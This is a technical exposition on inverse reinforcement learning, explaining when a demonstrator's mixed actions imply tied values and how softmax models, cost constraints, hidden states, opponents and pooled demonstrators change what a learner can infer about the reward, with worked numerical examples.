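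Evidence about the demonstrator's competence is a better basis for the tolerance. An employer may know how far a driver's usual costs exceed those of the best available route. The difficulty of finding the best action is also a rough guide, as it was for the coin-tossing agent on the perturbed grid. Sampling error needs a separate allowance, because a short record can make an optimal demonstrator look suboptimal.

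Even then, the evidence will usually support a range of tolerances. The learner can calculate the loss each candidate reward implies and compare it with that range. For the two-state demonstrator, five candidate rewards give the following results.

| Candidate reward | Smallest ε that admits it | Share of the best-to-worst difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for staying at X, 1.5 for leaving, 0 at Y | 0 | 0% |
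| 1 for each step at X, 0 at Y | 0.036 | 7% |
| 1 for staying at X, 0 for everything else | 0.107 | 14% |
| 1 for staying at X, 2 for leaving, 0 at Y | 0.214 | 43% |
| 1 for each step at Y, 0 at X | 0.464 | 93% |

The last column makes rewards on different scales comparable. Someone who is confident that the demonstrator loses less than 5% of what is at stake has to reject the simple guess that it likes being at X. If a loss of 10% is plausible, that guess remains possible, and explaining the one move in ten no longer requires a reward of 1.5 for leaving. The idea that the demonstrator prefers Y can be rejected at any reasonable tolerance.

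An exact tie always comes first in a table ordered by smallest ε, because it implies no loss, even when the task gives no reason to expect a tie. The smallest ε therefore doesn't measure probability. To estimate how probable a tie is, the learner also needs a prior over rewards and a model of how often the demonstrator makes mistakes of each size.

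## Modelling the mixing as noise or as a taste for randomness

The most common model of imperfect choice is the softmax model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ).

The sum runs over all the actions in the state. The temperature τ is a positive number in the same units as value. At a high temperature the demonstrator chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the best action. The softmax model gives every mistake a probability, whereas a tolerance only limits the total loss. The action frequencies therefore become the main evidence about the reward, although they carry no information under exact optimality.

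### Two derivations of the softmax formula

Economists derive the formula from hidden influences on each choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach, called dynamic discrete choice. At every step each action has a random "shock", seen only by the agent, that raises or lowers its value. For example, a driver who normally stays on the motorway might leave it one morning to buy coffee. The agent takes the action with the largest sum of Q(s, a) and shock. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail) with scale τ, the resulting probabilities are exactly softmax. On this account the demonstrator never makes a mistake, and its choices look random because the record omits part of its payoff.

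In machine learning, the usual derivation adds a bonus for randomness. The entropy of a policy in a state is H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the demonstrator's entropy at X is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin. In the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of r + τH. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that it then chooses its probabilities in each state to maximise

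Σ π(a | s)Q(s, a) + τH.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives the softmax formula.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats the two derivations as a single model. Sanghvi and colleagues show that the main estimation methods from the two fields are also equivalent when the shocks are Gumbel and the reward is linear in known features. Records of states and actions therefore can't show whether a demonstrator likes randomness or responds to shocks the observer can't see.

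In both derivations, Q includes the bonuses or favourable shocks that the agent expects later. A third version, Boltzmann rationality, uses the ordinary optimal values Q∗ instead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it a form of noisy optimality. In every state, a Boltzmann demonstrator takes the best action most often, whereas an entropy-seeking one may more often take a slightly worse action if it leads to states with more worthwhile options.

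### The example under softmax and under a quadratic penalty

At X the demonstrator stays nine times as often as it moves, so under the softmax model

Q(X, stay) − Q(X, move) = τ ln 9 ≈ 2.2τ.

If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, this difference is zero. Depending on the model, the same record therefore implies either that the demonstrator is indifferent at X or that it clearly prefers to stay there.

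The softmax model has the opposite weakness at Y. The exponential function is never zero, so a demonstrator that never stays at Y would have to find staying infinitely bad. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect most sensible algorithms to avoid the infinity by treating an unused action as having a small positive probability. Lazzati and Metelli explicitly set a floor on the estimated probabilities before taking logarithms. A floor of 1% makes staying at Y about 4.6τ worse than moving, and a floor of one in a million makes it 13.8τ worse. The data don't determine the size of this gap. Lazzati and Metelli's accuracy guarantee also assumes that the demonstrator takes every action at least as often as the floor, and the number of recordings it requires is inversely proportional to the floor.

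A quadratic penalty can explain both states. Suppose that instead of earning an entropy bonus the demonstrator pays (τ/2) Σ π(a | s)² at each step, which is smallest when it spreads its choices evenly. Shifting a little probability between actions now shows that Q(s, a) − τπ(a | s) must be equal for all the actions it uses, and no higher for an action it doesn't use. At X this gives

Q(X, stay) − 0.9τ = Q(X, move) − 0.1τ,

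so staying is better by 0.8τ. At Y the demonstrator always moves, so staying there has to be worse by at least τ, which is a perfectly ordinary number.

An entropy bonus and a quadratic penalty differ because, as an unused action's probability rises from zero, entropy increases at an infinite rate but the quadratic penalty falls at a finite one. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) illustrates this with one state and two actions worth 0 and 2. The agent takes the worse action 12% of the time with an entropy bonus of weight 1, but never with a quadratic penalty of the same weight.

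| Probability of moving at X | Exact optimality | Softmax | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.2τ | 0.8τ |
| 0.01 | 0 | 4.6τ | 0.98τ |
| 0.001 | 0 | 6.9τ | 0.998τ |
| 0 | at least 0 | infinite | at least τ |

The table shows how much better staying is than moving. The temperature means different things in the last two columns, so values should be compared only within a column. With the quadratic penalty, whether a probability is exactly zero still matters, because the last row is an inequality. But a single slip in a thousand visits now implies a difference of almost τ, whereas under exact optimality it would prove a tie.

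A common temperature also lets the learner compare mistakes in different states. Under the quadratic penalty, staying at Y must be a worse mistake than leaving X. The simple guess of a reward of 1 for each step at X and 0 for each step at Y conflicts with this, because it gives both mistakes a gap of 0.5. With that guess, explaining the mixing at X requires τ to be about 0.63, and the demonstrator would then sometimes stay at Y too. Lowering the reward for staying at Y to −0.13 or less removes the conflict. Assuming that the demonstrator chooses more carefully at Y than at X also removes it, but then the temperatures differ and the learner can no longer compare mistakes between the two states.

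### How far the frequencies determine the reward

If every action has positive probability and τ is known, the softmax model determines the reward up to shaping. Cao and colleagues prove this by solving the formula backwards. Softmax implies τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state including bonuses. Writing Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

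r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′).

The learner can choose any number v(s) for each state, and each choice gives exactly one reward.

Cao and colleagues demonstrate the ambiguity in an example with ten states, five actions, and random rewards and transitions. They run a fitting procedure from six random starting points, giving it the demonstrator's exact policy each time. The fitted rewards reproduce the policy almost perfectly but don't match the true reward. Limited data can't explain the mismatch, since the procedure has complete information. Observing a demonstrator with the same reward under another discount factor or other transitions can remove the ambiguity.

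When the demonstrator uses every action in every state, exact optimality and the softmax model leave the same freedom to choose v(s). Exact optimality allows every shaping reward, and the softmax model adds τ log π to each one, which shifts the set without shrinking it. The shift has a large effect because it ranks policies that are equally good under any shaping reward.

Because shaping doesn't affect differences in return between policies, a learner can set v to zero and use τ log π in place of the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues do this to compare policies without identifying the reward. Lazzati and Metelli get log π, up to rescaling, by averaging the consistent rewards under their prior. In the example, suppose for now that staying at Y is impossible, so the model doesn't have to explain why its probability is zero. Always staying at X then returns 1.07τ more than always leaving under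 every reward consistent with the softmax model, whereas the two returns are equal if the demonstrator is exactly optimal.

A perfect fit is no evidence for the softmax model, because any policy that gives every action positive probability has some reward that fits it perfectly. The model becomes testable when the learner restricts the reward. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for a reward that depends only on the state. In the example, the demonstrator can go to X or Y from either state. With a state-only reward, its preference between them must be the same in both states. If it chooses X nine times in ten at X, it must also choose X nine times in ten at Y.

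A demonstrator that could wait at Y but never did would fail this test. If it had no choice at Y, a state-only reward would fit, with X worth about 4.3τ more per step than Y. Exact optimality would allow only a constant state-only reward in that case.

### An unknown temperature

Doubling both τ and every reward leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so action frequencies alone determine only the ratio of reward to temperature. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore follow the usual convention of setting τ to 1. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the wrong positive temperature still ranks every policy correctly, provided the rest of the model is right.

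The size of a preference depends on the temperature, τ. Without knowing τ, a learner can't tell whether a difference of 2.2τ is trivial or important. One payoff difference known from another source is enough to determine τ. For example, if each step at X is worth 1 more than a step at Y, and waiting at Y is impossible, the frequencies at X imply τ ≈ 0.233.

If the record stays fixed as τ approaches zero, the difference of 2.2τ shrinks to zero and the forced tie returns. If the reward stays fixed instead, Cao and colleagues note that the demonstrator settles on an optimal action, so the mixing disappears in a state with a single best action.

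When two actions are exactly tied, the demonstrator still mixes them, but the model fixes the proportions. With the reward from earlier sections (1 for staying at X, 1.5 for leaving, and 0 for either action at Y), an entropy-seeking demonstrator stays at X 57% of the time as τ approaches zero. It slightly favours staying because it will have another real choice at X on the next step, while at Y it will almost always move. A Boltzmann demonstrator splits evenly. Neither demonstrator produces a nine-to-one split from an exact tie, so at a low temperature that split implies a near-tie, with a gap between the two values proportional to τ.

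### The reward for which the tie is always true

Exact optimality and the softmax model seem to disagree about X, but the forced tie holds in both. They disagree about which reward it applies to. Write the demonstrator's full objective as

F(d) = r·d − f(d),

where f(d) is the total penalty for concentrated choices when the occupancy measure is d. With an entropy bonus, f(d) = τ Σ d(s, a) log π(a | s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that any convex penalty on the action probabilities in each state becomes a convex function of the occupancy measure, so F is concave.

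Suppose the demonstrator's occupancy measure d_E maximises F over the polytope. For any other occupancy measure d, moving a small distance from d_E towards d stays inside the polytope and can't increase F. The slope of F in that direction is therefore zero or negative:

m·(d − d_E) ≤ 0, where m = r − ∇f(d_E).

The vector m is the marginal reward, the gradient of the full objective at the demonstrator's own occupancy measure. The inequality is equivalent to m·d ≤ m·d_E for every d, so the demonstrator is exactly optimal for the ordinary linear reward m. The earlier theorem then implies that all the actions it uses in a visited state must tie under m.

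This argument requires only that F has a gradient at d_E. The converse follows from concavity. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so if d_E is optimal for m, it also maximises F.

For the entropy bonus, the gradient of f is τ log π(a | s), so

m(s, a) = r(s, a) − τ log π(a | s).

Rare actions receive a large addition and common ones a small addition. Putting m into the tie equation for X, and again treating staying at Y as impossible, gives

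1.5·r(X, stay) − r(X, move) − 0.5·r(Y, move) = τ(1.5 ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) ≈ 2.14τ.

Staying at X twice therefore gives 2.14τ more reward than the round trip to Y. This is slightly less than 2.2τ because the Q values also include future entropy bonuses.

With the simple guess and τ ≈ 0.233, the marginal reward is 1.025 for staying at X, 1.537 for leaving and 0 for moving back from Y. These are 1.025 times the rewards of 1, 1.5 and 0 that produced a tie under exact optimality. A learner who assumes exact optimality finds the right numbers but mistakes them for the demonstrator's reward. Half a unit of the marginal reward for leaving comes from the entropy bonus.

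The demonstrator's loss of 1/28, or 0.036, in ordinary return also makes sense on this account, because the demonstrator collects 0.054 in entropy bonuses. In the version with hidden shocks, −τ log π(a | s) is the average shock to an action when the agent chooses it, if shocks average zero overall. The demonstrator leaves X when the shocks make leaving unusually attractive. Its average payoff on those visits, shocks included, equals its average payoff on visits when it stays.

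Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, in general, the rewards consistent with a demonstrator are the exactly consistent rewards, each with ∇f(d_E) added (limits on cost add further terms). With no penalty, f is zero and the result is the usual feasible set. With the entropy bonus, it is Cao and colleagues' formula. Under the quadratic penalty, the two sides of the tie equation differ by 0.795τ, close to the 0.8τ difference in action values.

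Changing the model therefore changes only the constant on the right-hand side of the equation at X. The objection that ties have probability zero no longer applies, however. Under the softmax model every reward produces mixing, and different rewards produce different frequencies, so an observed mixture doesn't require tied values.

The choice between r and m matters when training a new agent. If the penalty is strictly convex, as it is with entropy and the quadratic penalty, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that training on r with the same penalty reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure. In the example, the new agent then stays at X nine times in ten. Training on the simple guess without the bonus gives an agent that always stays. Training on m as an ordinary reward makes staying and leaving tie, so the agent may do either.

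The marginal reward also depends on the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator left X more often, the amount added for leaving would shrink, whereas an actual reward of 1.5 would not change.

If the demonstrator optimises only the reward r, the tie applies to r itself. We can't establish from one policy that the demonstrator optimises only r, because for each suitable penalty f, some r explains the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann made a related point in 2018, showing that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer both the reward and the behavioural model from one data set.

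### Using the wrong model

Lazzati and Metelli avoid the conflict by defining the exact-optimality model only for policies that are deterministic in the states under consideration. They use stochastic policies for the causal entropy and Boltzmann models. Their definitions therefore never force two actions the demonstrator uses to have equal values. This suits their purpose, but it excludes a demonstrator that is indifferent between two routes and tosses a coin.

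Suppose a learner applies the softmax model to such a demonstrator. Staying and leaving at X have equal value under the true reward, but the demonstrator stays nine times in ten out of habit. The learner wrongly infers a preference for staying. If the demonstrator had a habit of leaving instead, the learner would infer a preference for leaving. The mistake does no harm in the original environment, because always staying is still optimal under the true reward. But the learner would predict that the demonstrator needs a substantial extra reward to leave X every time, when any extra reward would be enough.

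The opposite mistake, treating slips as optimal choices, can lead to a large loss of reward. Suppose the demonstrator's true reward is 1 for each step at X, and it leaves X only by mistake. A learner that assumes exact optimality infers that staying and leaving have equal value, and an agent trained on the result may leave X at every opportunity. That agent's return is 1/4 below the best possible, a loss seven times the demonstrator's.

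Skalse and Abate (2022) prove theorems that give a similar ordering. They call a model robust to a kind of demonstrator if a learner using that model always recovers a reward with the right set of optimal policies. The exact-optimality model is not robust to any departure from its assumptions. The Boltzmann model is robust to any demonstrator that gives every action positive probability and whose most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones.

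The word "exactly" matters for ties. If two actions are both optimal, the demonstrator must use them equally often, which the habitual demonstrator doesn't do. The softmax learner therefore fails the criterion in that case, even though its agent loses no return. The criterion is too strict for someone who only wants good behaviour in the same environment, but it is right for someone who wants to know whether the tie is real.

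The Boltzmann model also fails when a demonstrator's usual choice isn't the best one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a boundedly rational agent that tends to take one route when an optimal agent would take another. A learner using the Boltzmann model would infer that the agent prefers the route it usually takes.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error as a distance between two rewards, from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, including both soft models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1.

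A demonstrator who very slightly prefers one policy behaves almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers the other, but the two rank the policies in opposite orders. The measure ignores the strength of the preference, so it counts mistaking one demonstrator for the other as an almost complete error.

The result is less serious if the temperature τ is known. Changing a Boltzmann demonstrator's probability of staying at X from 51% to 49% reverses the inferred preference, but only from 0.04τ in favour of staying to 0.04τ against, so the learner can report a near-tie in both cases. Knowing the temperature doesn't remove the sensitivity to the discount factor, however. Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three standard models, even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 for some rewards.

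## Looking for constraints, hidden information, opponents and pooled data

A demonstrator can mix actions even if it makes no mistakes, has no preference for randomness and is not indifferent between the actions. The theorem behind forced ties assumes that the demonstrator could have followed any policy, that nothing in the environment adapts to the policy it chose, and that a single agent produced the record. If one of these assumptions is false, a learner that relies on exact optimality will still derive a tie, but the tie may hold for some quantity other than the reward, or may not hold for any quantity.

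### A limit on average cost

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions in a single state. Action A gives a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of wear on a machine, while B gives no reward and causes no wear. Wear doesn't reduce the reward, but the average wear per choice may not exceed 0.3. The best policy is to play A as often as this limit allows, which is 30% of the time.

This is a constrained Markov decision process, a decision process with limits on one or more expected costs. A learner who doesn't know about the limit sees that the demonstrator plays both actions and concludes that their rewards are equal, although A's reward is higher by 1. An agent trained on that conclusion might play A every time and incur more than three times the permitted cost.

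The two actions do tie once we subtract a penalty for cost. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, A is worth 1 − λ and B is worth 0. The demonstrator would always play A if λ were below 1 and never if it were above 1. At λ = 1 the actions tie in reward minus penalty, which is the marginal reward of this problem. λ is also the rate at which the demonstrator's reward grows as the cap is raised, so raising the cap from 0.30 to 0.31 would earn it another 0.01.

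*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why even the right penalty doesn't turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. An ordinary problem always has a deterministic solution, but here neither deterministic policy is any good. With a penalty of 1, every mixture of A and B is optimal, including those that break the limit, so the limit itself is still needed to pick out the 30% mixture.

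Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe all the rewards that fit a demonstrator with known limits. The learner takes the exactly consistent rewards and, for each limit the demonstrator only just meets, adds any non-negative multiple of that limit's cost. In the example, A can be better than B by any amount λ ≥ 0, so the forced tie becomes an inequality. The learner can't infer the strength of the preference from the behaviour, since a demonstrator that valued A at 100 would also play it 30% of the time.

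The two-state demonstrator from earlier sections could also be obeying a limit. Suppose that each step at X gives a reward of 1 and each step at Y gives 0, but that the demonstrator may spend at most 9/14 of its discounted time staying at X. Its best policy is then to stay at X nine times in ten and always move at Y, as observed. The Lagrange multiplier on the limit is 1/3, and subtracting it from the reward for staying gives adjusted rewards of 2/3 for staying at X, 1 for leaving X and 0 at Y. These are two-thirds of the rewards of 1, 1.5 and 0 that produced a tie under exact optimality. The simple guess that the demonstrator likes being at X can therefore be right even though it sometimes leaves, because no policy within the limit does better.

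A learner who uses the softmax model can still make this mistake. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example with actions worth 0 and 2 and a temperature of 1, a constraint lowers the probability of the better action from 88% to a limit of 75%. A softmax learner who ignores the limit then infers that the actions differ in value by ln 3, or about 1.1, instead of 2.

The best sign of a constraint is a total that exactly equals a known limit, such as a delivery firm's average emissions matching its permit month after month. The number of mixed states is another clue, because a single limit is a poor explanation for a demonstrator that mixes in forty states. A limit cuts the occupancy polytope along a flat surface, and the new optimum is usually a corner where the cut crosses one of the old edges. A demonstrator on an edge mixes two actions in one state. More generally, according to *Reinforcement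 Learning* (2015), the optimal policy with L limits randomises in up to L states. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives a similar bound from earlier work by Altman and applies it to assigning patients to treatments.

The mixture may also depend on where the agent starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example where an agent starts in a left or a right state. Moving from left to right earns a reward but counts against a limit, and starting on the right allows more such moves. If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, it should stay there in a third of those cases. If it starts there 80% of the time, it should stay in three quarters of them. Without a limit, the best action in a state would not depend on how often the agent started there.

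Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the limits that demonstrators obey. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field. A single record can't separate the limit from the reward, because "A is no better than B" and "A is better but rationed" predict the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the limits as known and infer the reward, and they cite work by Malik and colleagues that takes the reward as known and infers the limits. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) looks for a constraint shared by several tasks.

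### States that look alike

Hidden information can also make a mixed policy the best one available. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that the agent can't tell apart. In state 1, action A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to state 2, while B gives −R and leaves it in state 1. In state 2, B gives R and moves the agent to state 1, while A gives −R and leaves it in state 2.

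An agent without memory must use the same action probabilities in both states. If it always plays A, it earns R at most once and −R at every later step, and always playing B is no better. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin earns zero per step on average. Singh and colleagues use the example to prove that the best stochastic policy without memory can beat every deterministic one by an arbitrarily large amount.

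Suppose that a learner can tell the states apart and assumes that the demonstrator can too. The learner sees both actions in both states, so it concludes that the demonstrator is indifferent between all policies. In fact, the demonstrator strictly prefers A in state 1 and B in state 2. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that could see the state would lose 2 by playing B once in state 1 or A once in state 2.

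What ties is the average value of each action across the two states, weighted by the time the agent spends in them. If p is the probability of playing A and both starting states are equally likely, the return is −½(2p − 1)², which is largest at p = ½. At that point, playing A slightly more often gains as much in state 1 as it loses in state 2. The balance is less obvious if the agent always starts in state 1:

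| Starting state | Best probability of A | Time in state 1 | Advantage of A in state 1 | Advantage of A in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | −2 |
| Always state 1 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

The advantages are calculated assuming that the agent keeps following the same policy. In the second row, 5/8 × 1.5 equals 3/8 × 2.5, so the average advantage is zero. But the agent plays A three times in four even in state 2, where A is the wrong action. A softmax learner would infer that the agent prefers A there, which is worse than inferring a tie.

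Mixing helps here because playing A more often sends the agent to the state where A is wrong. Hidden information alone doesn't lead to mixing. If the agent's choices didn't affect the next state, it should always pick the action that is better on average.

The earlier proof that a mixture is optimal only if its parts are optimal doesn't apply to this demonstrator, because it cannot follow one of the parts, the policy that plays the right action in each state. It can follow "always A" and "always B", but tossing a coin once at the start to choose between them returns −½, while tossing the coin at every step returns 0. Müller and Montúfar show that the occupancy measures available to an agent without memory are the part of the polytope that satisfies certain polynomial equations. That part can be curved, so it need not contain the straight lines that the proof relies on.

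Those equations also provide the telltale sign. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, write out the case in which each state always produces the same observation. For any two states s and s′ that look alike, and any action a,

d(s, a) × (time in s′) = d(s′, a) × (time in s).

A demonstrator that can't tell two states apart uses each action in the same proportion in both. A learner who finds the same unusual ratio, such as 73 to 27, in several states that call for different actions should suspect that the demonstrator can't distinguish them. In the two-state example from earlier sections, the demonstrator stays on 90% of visits to X and never at Y, so it can evidently tell X from Y.

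Counting the mixed actions is a further check. In their earlier paper, Müller and Montúfar cite a proof that an agent without memory never needs to randomise over more actions than there are states compatible with what it observes. So confusion between two states doesn't explain a mixture of five actions.

This explanation also requires that the demonstrator can't or doesn't use memory. In Singh and colleagues' example, an agent that alternates between A and B earns −R at most once and R at every step after that. An optimal agent with memory doesn't need to randomise, but it may still act differently on two visits to the same state because it saw different things before each one. If the learner can predict the demonstrator's choice from earlier observations, a tie in the current state is the wrong explanation.

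### An opponent who responds

Suppose a guard can check either the front or the back door of a warehouse each night, and a thief tries one of them. If both pick the same door, the thief gets nothing. Otherwise the guard loses 3 at the front or 1 at the back, and the thief gains the same amount. The guard's payoffs are:

| | Thief tries front | Thief tries back |
|---|---|---|
| Guard checks front | 0 | −1 |
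| Guard checks back | −3 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because whichever door the guard always checked, the thief would try the other one. In a mixed equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other can't gain by changing. If the thief tries the front with probability q, the guard's average payoff is −(1 − q) from checking the front and −3q from checking the back. These are equal when q = 1/4. If the guard checks the front with probability p, the thief's average payoff is 3(1 − p) from trying the front and p from trying the back. These are equal when p = 3/4. At these probabilities, the guard loses 0.75 a night on average.

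A learner who treats the thief's habits as a fixed part of the environment will infer that checking the front and checking the back have equal value to the guard. This is true, since either choice loses 0.75 against a thief who tries the front one night in four. But the learner may then infer that the guard could check the same door every night without losing more. A thief who noticed would switch doors, and the loss would rise to 1 if the guard always checked the front, or 3 if it always checked the back. If the learner leaves out the thief and assigns a fixed reward to checking each door, it will also conclude that the two doors matter equally, although a theft at the front causes three times the loss.

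*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the Lagrange multiplier on a constraint to an opponent in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks uniformly at random, every strategy earns zero on average, but only the even mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit by changing strategy. The guard's actions are likewise tied in value, but the thief's possible response, rather than the tie, explains why the guard mixes them three to one.

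Inverse game theory studies how to infer payoffs from such behaviour. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study which payoff tables fit an observed equilibrium in two-player games. For a table to fit, every action a player uses must do equally well against the opponent's mixture, and no unused action may do better. A table of zeros fits any equilibrium, just as a constant reward fits any policy. Barbara and colleagues prove that, as with a single demonstrator, exact inference is impossible unless each action in use has some minimum probability. Allowing approximate equilibria makes the problem learnable, but a very small tolerance requires many more observations.

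Frequencies matter more in a game, however, than in an ordinary decision process, because each player's tie (1 − q = 3q for the guard, 3(1 − p) = p for the thief) depends on the other player's probability. The guard's three-to-one ratio therefore shows that the front door is worth three times as much to the thief as the back. Even a learner who knew every action in use would still have to estimate how often each player takes it, so Barbara and colleagues' lower bound on the number of observations contains a term that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the payoffs.

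The first thing to look for is another agent that would profit from predicting the demonstrator. If there is one, the order of the demonstrator's choices is informative. A guard that checked the front for three nights and the back on the fourth would have the right frequencies, but a thief who worked out the pattern would take 1 on three nights and 3 on the fourth, averaging 1.5, twice the equilibrium loss. A demonstrator that only has to keep its average cost within a limit can follow a regular schedule without this penalty.

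In a mixed equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs can also have the unexpected effect of changing only the opponent's behavior. Suppose the guard's loss from a theft at the front rises from 3 to 9, while the thief's gains stay the same. In the new equilibrium, the guard still checks the front three nights in four, but the thief tries it one night in ten instead of one in four.

Observing several equilibria helps recover the payoffs, since each one gives ties with different coefficients. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) shows that enough equilibria, if they are sufficiently varied, determine the payoffs of the actions the players use. Another approach is to assume that each player responds to the other's mixture through a softmax rule. For payoffs that are linear in known features, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026)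 derives the exact condition under which only one payoff table then fits. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the softmax temperature along with the payoffs.

Freihaut and Ramponi, cited by Barbara and colleagues, warn that agents trained on approximately recovered payoffs may settle into a new equilibrium that performs arbitrarily badly in the original game.

### Several people in one record

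Learners often combine recordings from many people. Suppose 60% of the people always choose A and 40% always choose B. The pooled data look like one demonstrator who chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so a learner that assumes exact optimality must assign A and B equal value.

If everyone is exactly optimal for the same reward, A and B must both be optimal, so the tie is correct. If their rewards differ, each person may strictly prefer one action, with no ties. A and B need not tie on average either. If the 60% who choose A prefer it by 1 and the 40% who choose B prefer it by 5, the average preference is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 in favour of B, although most people choose A.

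The occupancy measure can't show that a record is pooled. The two-state demonstrator's behavior is a mixture of two deterministic policies. A population split 6/7 to 1/7 between those policies has the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator, so any method that starts by estimating the occupancy measure will treat the two alike.

People who broadly agree fall between those who share one reward and those whose rewards are unrelated. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that each teacher is exactly optimal for a randomly perturbed copy of an underlying reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the perturbations change the weights. One application they have in mind is aligning an AI system with the values of a society instead of one person.

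Pooling does limited harm if the aim is only to behave well. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that matches the average features of the recordings, as maximum entropy does, earns about as much under the underlying reward as the average teacher. With Gaussian perturbations, the average teacher's expected loss is at most proportional to the number of features times the standard deviation of the perturbations. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better, even with unlimited data. In their construction, each of three actions is optimal for a third of the teachers. Two different underlying rewards produce these proportions but favour different actions, so the recordings don't determine which action is best.

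The pooled frequencies can therefore be badly misleading about values. In one of their experiments, 500 simulated teachers choose among three actions. The first action has an underlying reward of 2 and the others have 2 − δ. The first does fairly well on both of two features, while each of the others does very well on one and badly on the other. Teachers whose perturbed weights lean towards one feature prefer the action that does very well on it. When δ is 1 and the perturbations have a standard deviation of 1, about a third of the teachers choose each action. Under either exact optimality or the softmax model, these frequencies would imply that all three actions have the same value, although the first action's reward is twice that of either of the others.

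When δ is smaller, the best action is the least popular. Noothigattu and colleagues can still identify it by searching for the underlying weights that best predict the observed proportions. Over 1,000 runs, their method found the right action essentially every time, except when δ was very close to zero. Choosing the most popular action failed whenever δ was well below 1. The method works only for problems with a single state, and it assumes that the perturbations are Gaussian. It also depends on explicitly modelling the disagreement between teachers, which a learner doesn't do if it treats the record as one demonstrator's work.

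To find out whether a record is pooled, the learner can separate it by person. Someone who mixes two actions 60/40 would make the same choice ten times in a row only about 0.6% of the time. If nearly everyone repeats the same choice that often, the mixing is between people. If the record doesn't identify people, the learner can compare repeated visits to the same state within one recording. Two choices by a consistent person always agree, while two independent choices by a 60/40 mixer agree 52% of the time. This check is impossible if the record has only one choice from each person.

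Separating the recordings doesn't show whether the people share a reward. Two groups with opposite preferences look the same as two groups with different habits and no preference. Noothigattu and colleagues cite methods that sort demonstrations into clusters and infer a separate reward for each cluster. Such a method would assign opposite rewards to the two groups in either case.

A constraint can produce the same pattern. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a theorem that a problem with W limits has an optimal solution that chooses at random among W + 1 deterministic policies once, at the start. A firm with a cap of 0.3 on average cost could therefore run action A on 30% of its machines and B on the rest. Each machine would always take the same action, so a learner who separated the record by machine would infer opposite preferences, when the firm actually prefers A and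 is limited in how often it can choose it.

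## Testing a tie with independent payoffs and changed environments

A learner who watches a demonstrator in only one environment can't tell whether a tie is real, because exact optimality and the softmax model both fit almost any behaviour. A constant reward makes every policy exactly optimal. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, the reward

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s)

makes that policy the best one for a demonstrator with an entropy bonus. This is the earlier formula for softmax rewards with the value of every state set to zero.

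Cao and colleagues point out that with n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, however long the record, so the policy alone cannot determine the reward. To separate the two explanations, the learner must learn the options' payoffs from another source, or change the environment and observe how the demonstrator responds.

### Guessing games with known payoffs

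If the learner can measure what each option is worth, it can check the tie directly. The tie is between long-run values, so in the two-state example, payoffs of 1 for staying at X, 1.5 for leaving and 0 at Y would confirm it, although the immediate payoffs differ. The check is easiest when a choice has no later consequences, because the immediate payoff is then the whole value.

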